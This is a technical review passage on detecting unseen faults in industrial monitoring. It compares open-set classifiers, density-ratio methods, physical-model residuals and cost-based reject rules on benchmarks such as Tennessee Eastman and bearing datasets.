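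The FGCRN system first trains a network to classify the known conditions. It then splits the features of each condition into as many clusters as there are operating modes. The designer has to supply this number, but the data need no mode labels. For a new sample, the system measures the Mahalanobis distance $d$ to the nearest cluster in the class that the network predicts.

To judge whether the distance is unusual, FGCRN fits a Weibull distribution, a flexible curve often used for extreme values, to the largest distances in the training data. The rejection score is

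$$q = 1 - \exp\left[-\left(\frac{d-\tau}{\lambda}\right)^{\kappa}\right]$$

where $\tau$, $\lambda$ and $\kappa$ are the fitted parameters. The system labels the sample as unknown if $q$ exceeds a preset threshold. A score of 0.95 means that the sample lies further out than about 95% of the most extreme training samples in its cluster. Li and colleagues call $q$ a probability of rejection, but it is not the posterior probability of an unseen class, because the calculation includes neither a prior nor an unseen-class density.

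The main test used the Tennessee Eastman process, a standard simulation of a chemical plant. Li and colleagues used thirteen known conditions (normal and twelve faults) and tested three held-out faults one at a time. The held-out faults were the loss of a feed, random variation in the temperature of the condenser's cooling water, and a fault with no cause given in the simulation's documentation. They repeated each test with six pairs of operating modes.

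The table gives the average accuracy for each held-out fault. An answer is correct if it names the right known condition or rejects an unseen fault. OpenMax also uses distances from class centres, but with one centre per class. ViM combines the class scores with a measure of how far the features depart from the main directions of variation in the training data.

| Method | Feed loss | Cooling-water variation | Unspecified fault | Mean |
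| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Softmax confidence | 93.8% | 83.0% | 71.8% | 82.9% |
| OpenMax | 92.9% | 69.2% | 57.4% | 73.2% |
| ViM | 95.3% | 64.2% | 62.1% | 73.9% |
| FGCRN with one cluster per class | 96.7% | 88.4% | 84.8% | 89.9% |
| FGCRN | 98.0% | 98.3% | 97.8% | 98.0% |

These accuracies can be well above zero even when a classifier never detects the unseen fault. The test set contained all the samples of the unseen fault but only a tenth of the samples from each of the thirteen known conditions. If the conditions were equally large, known samples outnumbered unseen ones by 1.3 to 1, and a classifier that labeled every known sample correctly but never rejected anything would score about 57%. OpenMax's 57.4% on the unspecified fault means that it missed nearly all of that fault's samples.

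The older methods' results depended heavily on which fault was unseen. Every method in the table did well on the loss of a feed, so a study that held out only this fault would have found little difference between them. Splitting the classes into clusters helped most with the other two faults. FGCRN's training also includes a term that pulls samples towards their cluster centres, and removing it lowered the mean accuracy to 92.9%.

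FGCRN detected 98.7% of the unseen samples on average, with a false alarm rate of 1.1%. With one sample every three minutes, that is about one false alarm every four and a half hours. An antenna with a window every four seconds would have about ten false alarms an hour at the same rate, without smoothing over time.

Li and colleagues also simulated a stirred tank reactor with eight known conditions and two held-out faults, both slow changes in the process. FGCRN's mean accuracy was 98.2%. The best of the six comparison methods, OpenMax, reached 70.7%, and softmax confidence reached 57.7%.

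The only physical system in the study was a heating and cooling rig at Wuhan University of Technology, with two faults, a blocked pump and a blocked pipe. Li and colleagues trained on normal operation and one fault, then tested on the other. FGCRN scored 99.7% and ViM scored 99.5%, so FGCRN's large advantage in the simulations almost disappeared. The two obvious blockages may be too easy to detect, so this result does not show that the methods are equally good on real plants. Softmax confidence scored only 22.8%, so the test did expose the weakness of an ordinary classifier.

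### Bearings at different speeds and loads

Bearings are a popular test case because public collections of their vibration signals exist. In *Physics-Informed Graph Learning with Uncertainty Awareness for Open-Set Domain Generalization*, Zhu, Long and Yuan (2026) used two such collections to test a system called PGU-OD. They trained it at one speed and load and tested it at another, so it had to recognise known faults under changed conditions and reject faults it had not seen in training.

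The network's first layer consists of wavelet filters, which respond to short bursts of vibration around particular frequencies. The system then connects each sample with similar ones and combines their features. For each known class $c$, it learns a centre $\mu_c$ and a scale $\sigma_c$, as for a round Gaussian with equal spread in every direction. It does not use the Gaussian densities to calculate the probability of an unseen class. It measures the distance $d_1$ from a sample to the nearest centre and the distance $d_2$ to the second nearest, then labels the sample as unknown if either

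$$\frac{d_1}{d_2} > 0.3 \qquad \text{or} \qquad d_1 > 3\sigma_c$$

The ratio rule rejects samples far from every class, because their distances to the two nearest centres are similar. It also rejects samples between two known classes. In the earlier tachometer example, with centres at 1 and 3, the rule would accept only readings between about 0.14 and 1.46 as normal, and would reject about half of all normal windows. The rule works only if training gathers each class tightly around its centre and keeps the centres far apart.

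The second rule resembles the three-standard-deviations test but has a different false alarm rate. For each class, training minimises an average of $\lVert z-\mu_c\rVert^2/\sigma_c^2 + \log\sigma_c$, where $z$ is the feature vector. On its own, this term is smallest when $\sigma_c^2$ is twice the mean squared distance from the centre. The limit of $3\sigma_c$ is then about 4.2 times the root-mean-square distance, and very few known samples would lie beyond it. The other training terms can change the scale, so a designer would have to measure the false alarm rate on separate data.

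Zhu and colleagues report the H-score, the harmonic mean of the accuracy on known classes and the detection rate on unseen ones. It penalises imbalance between the two, so a system with 99% accuracy on known classes and 50% detection of unseen ones scores 66%. The table shows averages over eight tests on each collection and the result of the hardest single test, in which the load on the bearing rose from 400 to 1,000 newtons. OSBP also trains on unlabelled data from the new conditions, while ACDPN is designed to learn features that do not depend on the conditions. KTR-BUNN estimates which samples carry over reliably between conditions.

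| Method | Case Western Reserve bearings | Paderborn bearings | Hardest Paderborn test |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| OSBP | 78.3 | 76.9 | 62.9 |
| KTR-BUNN | 95.1 | 85.8 | 65.1 |
| ACDPN | 93.8 | 88.4 | 64.4 |
| PGU-OD | 95.7 | 92.5 | 79.7 |

On the Case Western Reserve data, PGU-OD's average lead over KTR-BUNN was only 0.6 points. Motor speeds in these tests varied by less than 4%, from 1,730 to 1,797 revolutions per minute. The lead was clearer in the Paderborn tests, which involved larger changes in speed, torque or load.

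Some of the unseen classes were variants or combinations of faults the network already knew. The Case Western Reserve collection has damage to the inner ring, the outer ring or the balls, in three sizes each, and every combination of location and size counts as a separate class. In three of the eight tests, all the unseen classes were familiar faults in new sizes. A monitor that labelled these samples as the familiar fault would score lower, although its answer would be useful to a repair crew. On the Paderborn data, the only unseen class was combined damage to both rings, and the network had already seen damage to each ring separately.

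Zhu and colleagues also used the combined fault, the class treated as unseen, to choose the ratio threshold of 0.3. They compared several values by their H-scores on three of the Paderborn tests, and each score included results on that fault. Lower values rejected too many known samples, and performance fell sharply above 0.4. The reported average includes the same three tests. A team facing a truly unseen fault has no examples of it to use in choosing a threshold.

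### Testing without knowledge of the unseen faults

A team can avoid this problem by setting the threshold from known data alone. In *Augmenting Monte Carlo Dropout Classification Models with Unsupervised Learning Tasks*, Jin, Tan and colleagues (2019) set each threshold to give a chosen false alarm rate on normal training data. Their network has two outputs, a fault label and a reconstruction of the readings. They applied the reconstruction loss only to normal data, so a large reconstruction error suggests that the machine is not normal. Reconstruction also encourages the network to keep information about normal operation that a classifier might discard.

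Jin and colleagues report that their method detects unknown and early-stage faults better than a classifier or a reconstruction network alone. Their threshold can be set without examples of the test faults, though setting it on held-out normal data would be safer than using training data. Alternatively, a team could tune the threshold on one group of held-out faults and report results only for another.

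A study with thousands of test samples may still cover only a few unseen faults. Li and colleagues held out seven different faults across their three systems. Even if a monitor detected all seven, the 95% lower bound on the share of fault types it can detect would be only $0.05^{1/7}$, or 65%. That bound assumes that the seven are a random sample of the faults that could occur, but researchers choose faults that they can simulate or stage.

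Staged faults are often clearer than natural ones. The Case Western Reserve engineers used electrical discharges to machine pits of fixed sizes. Damage from wear can develop gradually, and Jin and colleagues point out that data on low-severity faults are hard to obtain and often missing from training sets. A monitor that detects the machined pits may therefore miss the early damage that a maintenance team most wants to find.

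The share of unseen samples in the benchmarks is also far higher than in service. If unseen faults made up 0.1% of windows, a monitor with FGCRN's error rates would flag about eleven known windows for every unseen one. Both recent studies score each sample separately, so they do not show whether combining evidence over time would remove these false alarms, or how long the monitor would take to report a fault. The antenna tests followed faults over time, but only for a few minutes each.

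## Unseen classes that look familiar and known classes that look new

Even a monitor with perfectly calibrated probabilities, where events given a 2% probability happen 2% of the time, would make some errors. Suppose an unseen fault occupies 2% of windows and produces exactly the same features as normal operation. The fault and normal operation then have equal densities everywhere, so Bayes' rule gives the unknown state a probability of 2% in every window. That probability is correct, but it does not distinguish the faulty windows from the normal ones.

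Known classes can cause the opposite error. A healthy machine running at a load that was missing from the training data may produce readings with very low density under the model of the known classes, so the monitor labels them unknown. Recalibrating on the old recordings does not help, because they contain no examples of the new load.

### Features that a classifier has no reason to learn

Li, Lu and colleagues (2025), in *Position*, attribute many missed novelties to training, which only pushes a network to separate its own classes. The network may therefore never learn the features that would distinguish a new class. The experiments are in an extended version of the paper, *Out-of-Distribution Detection Methods Answer the Wrong Questions*.

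In one experiment by Li and colleagues, a network learned to classify CIFAR-10 images of airplanes, cats and trucks with 95% accuracy. Almost any sign of an animal is enough to pick out the cats, so the network did not need features that distinguish cats from dogs. When it was shown dogs, their features overlapped almost completely with those of the cats. The Mahalanobis distance detected the dogs with an AUROC of 0.537, barely better than chance.

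Softmax confidence has the same weakness. A small network trained on cars and trucks labelled dogs as trucks about as confidently as it labelled real trucks. Confidence can also be low for familiar images, such as photographs containing objects from several known classes. Softmax confidence separated such photographs from novel ones with an AUROC of only about 0.6. Across 14 ImageNet models and three collections of novel images, it missed an average of 66.5% of the novel images at a false alarm rate of 5%.

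The same could happen on a machine. If motor current alone separates all the known faults, a classifier may learn to ignore the temperature sensor. A failing bearing that raises only the temperature would then barely change the classifier's internal features, so no distance computed from them could reveal the fault.

### How much of the error is irreducible

Li and colleagues measured the overlap by training a linear classifier to separate known from novel images using the final-layer features of an ImageNet model. Unlike a real detector, this "oracle" had examples of the novel images to train on. They tested it on held-out images from the same collections and treat its shortfall from an AUROC of 1 as an error that no detector using those features can avoid.

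The hardest dataset was ImageNet-OOD, which contains objects outside the 1,000 ImageNet classes. Even the largest model tested, a version of DINOv2 pretrained on internet-scale data, had an irreducible error of over 5% on it.

Real detectors did considerably worse than the oracle because they have no information about which features matter. When Li and colleagues used the novel images to choose how many principal components to keep, the AUROC of the Mahalanobis distance rose by more than 10 percentage points on average. But the components that worked best for ImageNet-OOD worsened detection of textures and iNaturalist photographs. Tuning a monitor's features to one held-out fault could likewise make it worse at detecting another.

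The oracle can overstate the irreducible error because it is a linear classifier, which can miss differences that a density model would catch. For example, if the known data form clusters at −3 and 3 and an unseen class lies at 0, a linear score does no better than chance, while a density model can separate the unseen class from the known data almost perfectly. This limitation matters less with hundreds of features.

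It can also understate it. *Dataset Identity, Not Novelty* (2026) points out that a detector that has learned to recognise only one collection of outliers will still work perfectly on held-out images from that collection. The oracle could have used such differences between collections.

The limit also applies only to the features tested. *Representation Trajectories Matters* (2026) found that novel images overlapped more with known ones at a network's final layer, even though the known classes became easier to separate with depth. Tracking how the features change from layer to layer led to fewer missed images in 150 of 160 comparisons with the relative Mahalanobis distance, and in 135 of 160 with the nearest-neighbour score. A classifier may therefore have discarded information that a density model could still use from an earlier layer.

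Overlap remains a serious problem for current models. *Fi-ImageNet-1k* (2026) takes its novel images from ImageNet's own validation set, which removes many of the differences between collections. With each of the eight supervised models, even the best of 21 detectors accepted most of the novel images as known at a false alarm rate of 5%.

Fault monitoring resembles this harder test, because the same sensors record both known and unseen faults. *Beyond the Class Subspace* (2026) studied classifiers trained on a single type of image and tested them on held-out classes of that type. Its training method improved detection, but some overlap remained, and the paper calls the problem largely unsolved.

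General-purpose features may not help with machine parts either. According to *A Systematic Analysis of Out-of-Distribution Detection Under Representation and Training Paradigm Shifts* (2025), models like CLIP, which learn from images and their captions, represent the type of object more strongly than its defects. Scratched or dented parts can therefore have features close to those of undamaged ones.

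### Adding scores or an extra class

One possible remedy is to combine a distance score with softmax confidence, since each may detect unseen classes that the other misses. Li and colleagues tested this with Hybrid-Add, which puts the Mahalanobis distance and softmax confidence on a common scale and adds them. It improved the detection of textures for some models but had no clear advantage on iNaturalist or ImageNet-OOD. Adding the scores cannot separate a dog from a cat if the model extracts the same features from both, because each score is then the same for both animals.

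These results do not count directly against Smyth's hybrid, which takes the probability of the unknown state from its density models alone.

Training with an extra class for outliers can lead a network to learn new features, but only those that separate the outliers it sees in training. Li and colleagues trained a network on keyboards and porcupines, with cups and skyscrapers as the outliers. It then detected bottles and cans as outliers, which are similar to cups, but not hamsters and mice, which are closer to porcupines. Shah's near-perfect results with an extra class do not contradict this, because that test included no unseen leaf disease.

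Outlier exposure trains a network to be unsure about outliers. In Li and colleagues' tests, it improved the detection of most kinds of novel image, but it reduced classification accuracy by more than 10% when they added blur or noise to images of the known classes or used photographs from another source. A fault monitor trained this way might detect more unseen faults but recognise known ones less reliably at a new load.

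### When a better density model detects worse

Li and colleagues also found that a density model that fits the known data better can be worse at detecting novelty. They fitted one Gaussian per class to the features of an ImageNet network, then gradually replaced the covariance matrix with the identity matrix, which gives every feature the same variance and no correlation with the others. The fit to the known images worsened, but the AUROC for ImageNet-OOD rose steadily. In a separate test, they trained flows of different sizes on photographs of faces. Beyond a certain point, flows that fitted the faces better were worse at detecting CIFAR-10 images.

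*Decodable but Not Detectable* (Balachandran, 2026) offers an explanation for the first result. The Mahalanobis distance gives less weight to directions in which the known data vary widely, which hurts detection if the novelty lies in those directions. Suppose the known data have a standard deviation of 10 in one direction and 1 in each of a hundred others, and an unseen class is shifted by 10 in the wide direction. The average squared Mahalanobis distance rises only from 101 to 102, while its standard deviation among known inputs is 14. The average ordinary squared distance rises from 200 to 300, with a standard deviation of 142. Relative to normal variation, this increase is ten times larger than the increase in the squared Mahalanobis distance.

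The best weighting depends on the unseen class, so this does not make the identity matrix a better choice in general. For one model, Janiak and colleagues found most of the evidence of novelty in the directions with the least variation.

Li and colleagues illustrate the general problem with one feature. The known data follow a Gaussian with mean 0 and standard deviation 1, and the novel data follow a Gaussian with mean 2 and the same standard deviation. A threshold on the true known-class density flags readings far from 0 on either side and has an AUROC of 0.855. Moving the model's mean far to the left makes it fit the known data very badly, but the threshold then flags only high readings. The AUROC rises to 0.921, the highest possible for these two distributions.

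### How far the objection reaches Smyth's method

Li and colleagues conclude that detectors should estimate the probability that an input comes from a different distribution. By Bayes' rule, this probability is proportional to $p(x \mid U)/p(x)$, where $p(x)$ is the density of all inputs. Smyth's formula calculates this probability, so the method estimates the right quantity. In the one-feature example, it reaches an AUROC of 0.921 when the known-class and unseen-class densities are both accurate.

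| Assumed unseen-class density | AUROC |
| --- | --- |
| Gaussian centred on 2 (correct) | 0.921 |
| Uniform | 0.855 |
| Gaussian centred on −2 | 0.079 |

As before, using a uniform density for the unseen classes does no better than a threshold on the known-class density. A confident but wrong guess at the unseen-class density is far worse, since it makes the actual faults look more familiar than normal data. A ratio is therefore the right quantity to test, but the result still depends on the density the designer chooses for unseen classes. Meinke and Hein's guarantee does not remove this dependence, because it covers only inputs far from the known data.

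The argument about missing features applies most directly to density models built on a classifier's internal features, such as OpenHybrid's. Smyth's density model used features computed from the sensor readings, so a designer could include some that the classifier ignores, but someone has to choose them. Modeling the density of all the raw inputs avoids that choice but has other problems. For example, flow models gave images of house numbers a higher density than they gave their own training images.

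*Probabilistic Machine Learning for Uncertainty-Aware Diagnosis of Industrial Systems* (Mohammadi, Krysander and colleagues, 2025) compares two novelty checks that differ in which input changes they can detect. One measures disagreement among several networks that predict a sensor's reading, and it may miss a change in an input that the networks learned to ignore. The other, a one-class support vector machine, draws a boundary around the training inputs and can react to a change in any of them. The support vector machine gave fewer overall diagnosis errors on a simulated water system and a truck's exhaust system, but the networks did better on a petrol engine. Mohammadi and colleagues note that such boundaries become less reliable as the number of inputs grows.

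### Replies to the argument

Balachandran gives the most direct reply, regarding the findings as complementary to those of Li and colleagues but showing that some apparent failures have a simpler cause. A detector tested on scanned documents had an AUROC of 0.326 for memos, far below chance. The test treated memos as novel, but the training data included them, so the detector correctly scored them as familiar. After Balachandran removed the memos and retrained the network, the AUROC rose to 0.911. A team testing a fault monitor should therefore check that the monitor's training data contains no recordings of the "unseen" fault.

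Correcting such mistakes did not remove the gap that Li and colleagues describe. In 19 clean tests, a linear classifier trained with labelled novel examples reached AUROCs of 0.87 to 1.00, and no detector without such examples closed the gap. For newsgroup posts about Macintosh hardware, the classifier reached 0.88 and the detectors 0.51 to 0.60. The features contained the information needed to distinguish novel examples, but the known data did not show which differences in the features mattered.

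Other work supports using a ratio. Zhang and Wischik, in *Falsehoods that ML researchers believe about OOD detection*, had already argued that it is a principled method in its own right, not just a repair for failed density models. *Rethinking Jailbreak Detection of Large Vision Language Models with Representational Contrastive Scoring* (2025) accepts Li and colleagues' diagnosis and uses outlier examples to approximate the ratio.

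Estimating the ratio well is difficult even with plenty of outliers. *One-Step Score-Based Density Ratio Estimation* reports that older neural estimators struggled to exceed an AUROC of 0.60 with CIFAR-10 as the known data, while its own method reached 0.89. These results show that the ratio can work when the outliers are informative, but they do not refute Li and colleagues' warning that future novelties may look different each time.

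### A healthy machine at a new load

Li and colleagues point out that users often want a system to keep working when conditions change, rather than flag every difference from training. A density model of raw signals cannot separate the differences that matter from those that don't.

Suppose a motor draws 0.5 amperes (A) for each newton-metre of load, plus random noise with a standard deviation of 0.2 A. During training, the load averaged 20 newton-metres with a standard deviation of 2. The current therefore averaged 10 A with a standard deviation of about 1 A, mostly because the load varied.

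| Situation | Current | Distance from training average | Distance from current expected at that load |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Healthy, load of 30 | 15 A | 4.9 standard deviations | 0 |
| Fault adds 1 A, load of 16 | 9 A | 1.0 standard deviation | 5 standard deviations |

A density model of the current alone flags the healthy motor and accepts the faulty one. Measuring the current relative to the load corrects both errors. *Hybrid Deep Fault Detection and Isolation* (Arias Chao, Goebel and colleagues, 2020) describes the same masking effect in aircraft engines, whose readings change constantly with flight conditions.

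Adding the load $w$ to the density model as another feature is not enough, because an unusual load then lowers the density by itself. The ratio in Smyth's formula shows what to do instead:

$$\frac{p(x, w \mid U)}{p(x, w \mid K)} = \frac{p(w \mid U)}{p(w \mid K)} \times \frac{p(x \mid w, U)}{p(x \mid w, K)}$$

The first factor compares how often each load occurs with unseen faults and with known conditions. If operators choose the load without regard to faults, this factor is 1, and only the readings at the given load matter. A uniform unseen-class density over both current and load contradicts that assumption, because a rare load then counts as evidence of a fault. If heavy loads cause more faults, the designer can use a higher prior at those loads.

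### Conditioning on the operating point

A monitor can condition on the operating point by learning how the readings normally depend on it. Splitting each class by operating mode, as FGCRN does for chemical plants, covers the modes that appeared in training, but the monitor has to extrapolate to a new load. If the healthy motor in the example drew 15.6 A at a load of 30, the straight-line rule would be off by three standard deviations, and the monitor could raise a false alarm.

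*Feature Reconstruction and Monitoring of Load Test Data under Varying Environmental Conditions* (2026) compares a temperature-dependent method with two alternatives on strain measurements from a bridge. The alternatives raised false alarms in early December, when temperatures fell below 5°C, and failed to detect the extra masses placed on the bridge in load tests. For the temperature-dependent method, the paper suggests that sparse training data may have made some estimated covariances inaccurate and caused false alarms.

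*Early Fault Detection on CMAPSS with Unsupervised LSTM Autoencoders* (2026) used regression to remove the effects of operating conditions from simulated jet engine data, but the effects that remained were still the main source of error in the data sets with several operating regimes. Sudden load changes could also cause brief false alarms, so the monitor raises an alert only after five unusual windows in a row.

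*Continuous Test-time Domain Adaptation for Efficient Fault Detection under Evolving Operating Conditions* (Sun and Fink, 2025) describes TARD, a monitor that adapts while the machine runs. Such a monitor could adapt to a fault and start treating it as normal. To prevent this, TARD separates control variables, such as the air and water flowing into a plant, from measurements of how the plant responds. One network reconstructs the measurements, and a small second network corrects the reconstruction using only the control variables. The corrected reconstruction therefore changes when the controls change, but a change in the measurements that the controls don't explain still counts as evidence of a fault.

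They tested TARD on two facilities that pump mixtures of fluids through pipes. The table compares TARD's AUROC with that of the reconstruction network without adaptation.

| Facility and fault | No adaptation | TARD |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Cranfield, blocked air line | 0.61 | 0.61 |
| Cranfield, blocked water line | 0.63 | 0.67 |
| Cranfield, blocked separator input | 0.73 | 0.83 |
| PRONTO, air leak | 0.78 | 0.92 |
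| PRONTO, diverted flow | 0.50 | 0.78 |

TARD may classify a blocked air line as a new operator setting, because it treats the measured air flow as a control variable and a blockage can reduce that flow. Using the requested flow instead would avoid this, if the plant records it.

Timing is another clue. *Robust Fault Detection in Mechanical Multimodal Time Series via Self-Supervised Cross-Modal Reconstruction* (2026) assumes that a machine that was healthy just before a change in operating conditions is still healthy just after it. Smyth's hidden Markov model relies on a similar assumption that states persist. The assumption is reasonable for most changes, but it fails when the change itself causes damage or when a higher load reveals a defect that had no effect at a lower one.

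### Residuals from a physical model

A physical model can predict the readings at loads that nobody has recorded. The monitor then checks the residual, the measured value minus the predicted value. In the motor example, this is the current minus 0.5 times the load. If the model holds at the new load, a healthy machine's residuals stay in their usual range.

Sharma and Bhowmik (2026) demonstrate this in *SPECTRA* with simulated buildings. In one test, they changed the temperature and the forces acting on a healthy structure. A statistical novelty score exceeded its limit for a long period, but the typical size of the residual changed by less than 0.1%. In another test, one storey lost 30% of its stiffness while the temperature varied, and the residual grew about 800-fold. SPECTRA raises an alarm only if the residual and a statistical score both exceed their limits for several windows in a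 row. It detected the damage after four seconds and raised no alarm for the healthy building.

Such a clean separation is unlikely in practice. Sharma and Bhowmik gave the physical model the exact properties of the simulated healthy building and the exact forces acting on it, and they acknowledge that this makes the size of the residuals optimistic. A model of a real building has errors that may change with the load.

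*PIA* (2026) addresses part of this problem by testing physical relations before using them. An AI agent proposes 4 to 24 residuals for a system, and software fits each one to some of the normal data and checks it on the rest. This rejects relations that hold in textbooks but not in the recordings. The software also artificially shifts individual signals to see whether a residual responds. These checks cannot confirm a relation under conditions that the normal data do not cover.

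Arias Chao and colleagues instead adjust the physical model's parameters until it reproduces the readings, then give the adjusted parameters and the model's estimates of unmeasured quantities to a neural network. A worn engine part may affect many sensors but change only one model parameter, which makes the fault easier to locate.

A monitor can also check whether its predictions are reliable before using a residual. Mohammadi and colleagues use physical equations to decide which signals each network should predict, and train the networks on normal data. The monitor raises an alarm only when a residual is large relative to the noise the networks predict at that moment. If the networks' predictions disagree too much, the monitor treats the conditions as unfamiliar and ignores that residual. The table shows the effect of adding this novelty check.

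| System | False alarms on normal data | Missed faults | Alarms from residuals that a fault should not affect |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Simulated water tanks | 1.2% → 1.2% | 15.1% → 16.8% | 9.1% → 2.2% |
| Truck exhaust treatment | 3.8% → 3.7% | 47.9% → 50.9% | 4.7% → 4.0% |
| Petrol engine | 0.5% → 0.5% | 35.9% → 38.4% | 0.7% → 0.4% |

False alarms on normal data fell mostly because the threshold was adjusted to the expected noise, which cut them from 4.3% to 1.2% on the water tanks and from 15.0% to 3.8% on the truck system. Adding the novelty check hardly changed these rates. The check mainly stopped misleading residuals from pointing to the wrong fault, but it also led to more missed faults. A fault can push a machine into unfamiliar conditions just as a new load can, so a monitor that ignores residuals in those conditions will sometimes discard evidence of the fault.

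## Acting on an unknown result

The best action for an operator depends on both the probability of an unseen fault and how serious each possible mistake would be.

### Choosing the cheapest action

An operator can treat a known fault, look for an unknown one or carry on. Let $C(a, s)$ be the cost of action $a$ when the machine is in state $s$, which is either a known class $i$ or the unknown state $U$. The expected cost of an action weights these costs by the hybrid model's probabilities:

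$$\text{cost}(a \mid x) = \sum_i C(a, i)\; p(i \mid x) + C(a, U)\; p(U \mid x)$$

Taking the action with the lowest expected cost in each window minimizes the overall average cost, as long as each decision affects only its own window.

Suppose that missing a fault costs 100 times as much as a needless inspection. The other costs in the table are invented figures, in units of one needless inspection. The table excludes the cost of the repair itself, which is necessary in any case.

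| Action | Machine is normal | Machine has fault A | Machine has an unseen fault |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Carry on | 0 | 100 | 100 |
| Report fault A | 1 | 0 | 10 |
| Report "unknown" | 1 | 2 | 0 |

Reporting fault A costs 10 if the machine has an unseen fault, because the crew brings the wrong parts. Reporting "unknown" costs 2 if the machine has fault A, because the crew has to search for a fault that the monitor could have identified. The next table gives the expected cost of each action for four windows.

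| Normal | Fault A | Unknown | Carry on | Report fault A | Report "unknown" |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| 99.5% | 0.4% | 0.1% | **0.50** | 1.01 | 1.00 |
| 98% | 1.5% | 0.5% | 2.00 | 1.03 | **1.01** |
| 6.6% | 59.6% | 33.8% | 93.4 | 3.4 | **1.3** |
| 5% | 90% | 5% | 95 | **0.55** | 1.85 |

In the second row, the machine is almost certainly normal, but inspecting it still has a lower expected cost than carrying on. If the crew's search costs are ignored, this is true whenever the total probability of a fault exceeds 1/101, or about 1%. In the third row, fault A is the most probable state, but reporting "unknown" has a lower expected cost than naming fault A. With these costs, the monitor should name fault A only if it is more than five times as probable as an unseen fault.

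With such a low threshold, the decision depends heavily on the prior. If normal and unknown are the only states, inspection is worthwhile when the odds of an unseen fault exceed 1 to 100. With a prior of 2%, a density ratio of 0.49 is enough, so the monitor would call a crew even for a window that fits both states equally well. With the prior of 0.02% from the earlier maintenance example, the ratio has to exceed about 50.

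Smyth and Mellstrom suggest building the costs into the unseen-class density. A separate decision rule is easier to check, because engineers can debate how well the density describes faults, and a manager can change the costs without changing the density.

### Ambiguous windows and unfamiliar ones

Chow (1957) assigned costs to the errors, rejections and correct readings of machines that read characters. *Probability of Error, Equivocation, and the Chernoff Bound* (Hellman and Raviv, 1970) gives the resulting rule, which rejects an input when its highest posterior probability is below a threshold that depends on the relative costs of errors and rejections. If a rejection costs a fifth as much as an error, the threshold is 80%.

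Chow's later paper, *On optimum recognition error and reject tradeoff* (1970), shows that the error rate can be calculated from the rejection rates at different thresholds, which can be measured without labels. But the calculation assumes the posterior probabilities are correct, and an unseen class makes them wrong.

Franc, Prusa and Paplham (2023), in *Reject option models comprising out-of-distribution detection*, extend the rule to unseen classes. Let a wrong label on a known-class input cost 1, and let any label on an unseen-class input cost $\ell$. Rejection costs $r_K$ for a known class and $r_U$ for an unseen one. As before, $c(x)$ is the class model's highest probability. Labelling the input then has an expected cost of $p(K \mid x)\,[1 - c(x)] + p(U \mid x)\,\ell$, and rejecting it costs $p(K \mid x)\,r_K + p(U \mid x)\,r_U$. Rejection is cheaper when

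$$[1 - c(x)] + (\ell - r_U)\,\frac{p(U \mid x)}{p(K \mid x)} > r_K$$

The first term measures ambiguity and the second measures novelty. If unseen classes never occur, the second term is zero and the rule reduces to Chow's rule. If the class model is always certain, the decision depends only on the density ratio and the prior odds.

This also explains why the score $s_2 = p(K \mid x)\,c(x)$ did well in the earlier image experiments. If all wrong labels are equally bad and all rejections are equally bad, the rule above reduces to a threshold on $s_2$. The score is then the best one for deciding whether to trust a label, although it is not the best for detecting unseen classes.

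Neither the density ratio nor class uncertainty can replace the other. *Plugin estimators for selective classification with out-of-distribution detection* (Narasimhan, Jitkrittum and colleagues, 2023) gives an example in which all the known classes are equally probable at every input. With four known classes, the class model's top probability is always 25%, so Chow's rule rejects either everything or nothing, wherever the unseen class lies. In an artificial test by Franc and colleagues, a detector had to accept at least 70% of known-class inputs and at most 20% of unseen-class ones. The density ratio alone gave an error rate of 15.7% on the accepted known-class inputs, and the best combination of both terms gave 13.3%. Class uncertainty alone could not meet the limits.

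A single "reject" output omits the reason for the rejection, which a repair crew needs. Suppose one window gives fault A 50%, fault B 49% and the unknown state 1%, while another gives fault A 50%, fault B 1% and the unknown state 49%. Both score 0.50 on $s_2$. A test that distinguishes A from B will almost certainly identify the fault in the first window, but in the second it could easily lead the crew to look for a fault that isn't there. For the second window, the crew should check for fault A but be ready for an open-ended search, and someone should save the data.

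The software remedies also differ. If faults A and B produce overlapping features, the monitor needs another feature or sensor to separate them, because more recordings will not help. To recognize an unseen fault, the monitor needs recordings of that fault.

All these rules assume accurate probabilities, but *Classification with Rejection Based on Cost-sensitive Classification* (2020) points out that Chow's rule only requires knowing which side of the threshold a probability is on. With a threshold of 80%, true probabilities of 88% and 96% lead to the same decision. Errors that move a probability across the threshold change the decision, and *Multiple Reject Thresholds for Improving Classification Reliability* (2000) proposes a separate threshold for each class to reduce their effect.

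### Twenty-two false flags a day

A monitor with four-second windows makes 21,600 decisions a day, so a false alarm rate of 0.1% produces about 22 false flags a day before any smoothing over time.

Unseen faults are far rarer than false flags. The machine in the earlier maintenance example fails once a month, and 15% of its failures are of a new kind, so it has an unseen fault about once every 200 days. In that time the monitor raises about 4,400 false flags. If a crew inspected the machine after each one, the inspections would cost 44 times as much as missing the fault.

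This seems to contradict the rule that inspection is worthwhile above a 1% probability of a fault. The mistake is to judge each window separately, which treats an hour-long fault as 900 chances to lose 100 units. The probability that a new unseen fault starts in any given window is only about 1 in 4.4 million. If the monitor flags every window of an unseen fault and 0.1% of normal windows, one flag after a long normal run raises the probability of an unseen fault to 0.02%, so the operator should carry on. A second flag in a row raises it to 19%, which makes an inspection worthwhile.

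If false flags were independent, two in a row would occur about once in 46 days. In practice they come in runs, because a gust of wind or an unusual load can last for many windows, so a team should count separate episodes of false flags in its own recordings. Waiting for the second window costs little if the damage builds up slowly. For example, a fault that costs 100 units over an hour costs about 0.11 units in four seconds. A fault that can wreck the machine in four seconds needs a separate, faster protection system.

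Different actions can also have different thresholds. Saving a window of data uses very few resources, so a monitor can do it after a single flag. At 22 false flags a day, it would save a minute and a half of unneeded recordings daily.

### Turning flagged windows into new classes

The Jet Propulsion Laboratory planned to warn operators and save the flagged data, which Smyth hoped to eventually split into new states of the model. An algorithm by Stolcke and Omohundro could already build the states of a hidden Markov model from data, but only for discrete features.

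With discrete features, such as a list of error codes, the same values recur, so a program can count how often each code appears in two sets of windows and compare the counts. With continuous features, no two windows are exactly alike, so the program needs an assumption about how much windows from the same fault can differ. Suppose the flagged windows have tachometer noise levels near 7 and near 9. These are two groups if a fault's noise level typically varies by 0.2, but they may be one if it varies by 1 or more.

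The shape of the data doesn't settle the question either. Two equally common faults with Gaussian readings of the same width produce a single hump if their centres are less than two standard deviations apart. Conversely, one fault can form several groups if it occurs at several loads, or a long trail if it slowly gets worse. False flags also obscure the shape. In the example above, 4,400 of them would be mixed with the 900 windows from one unseen fault.

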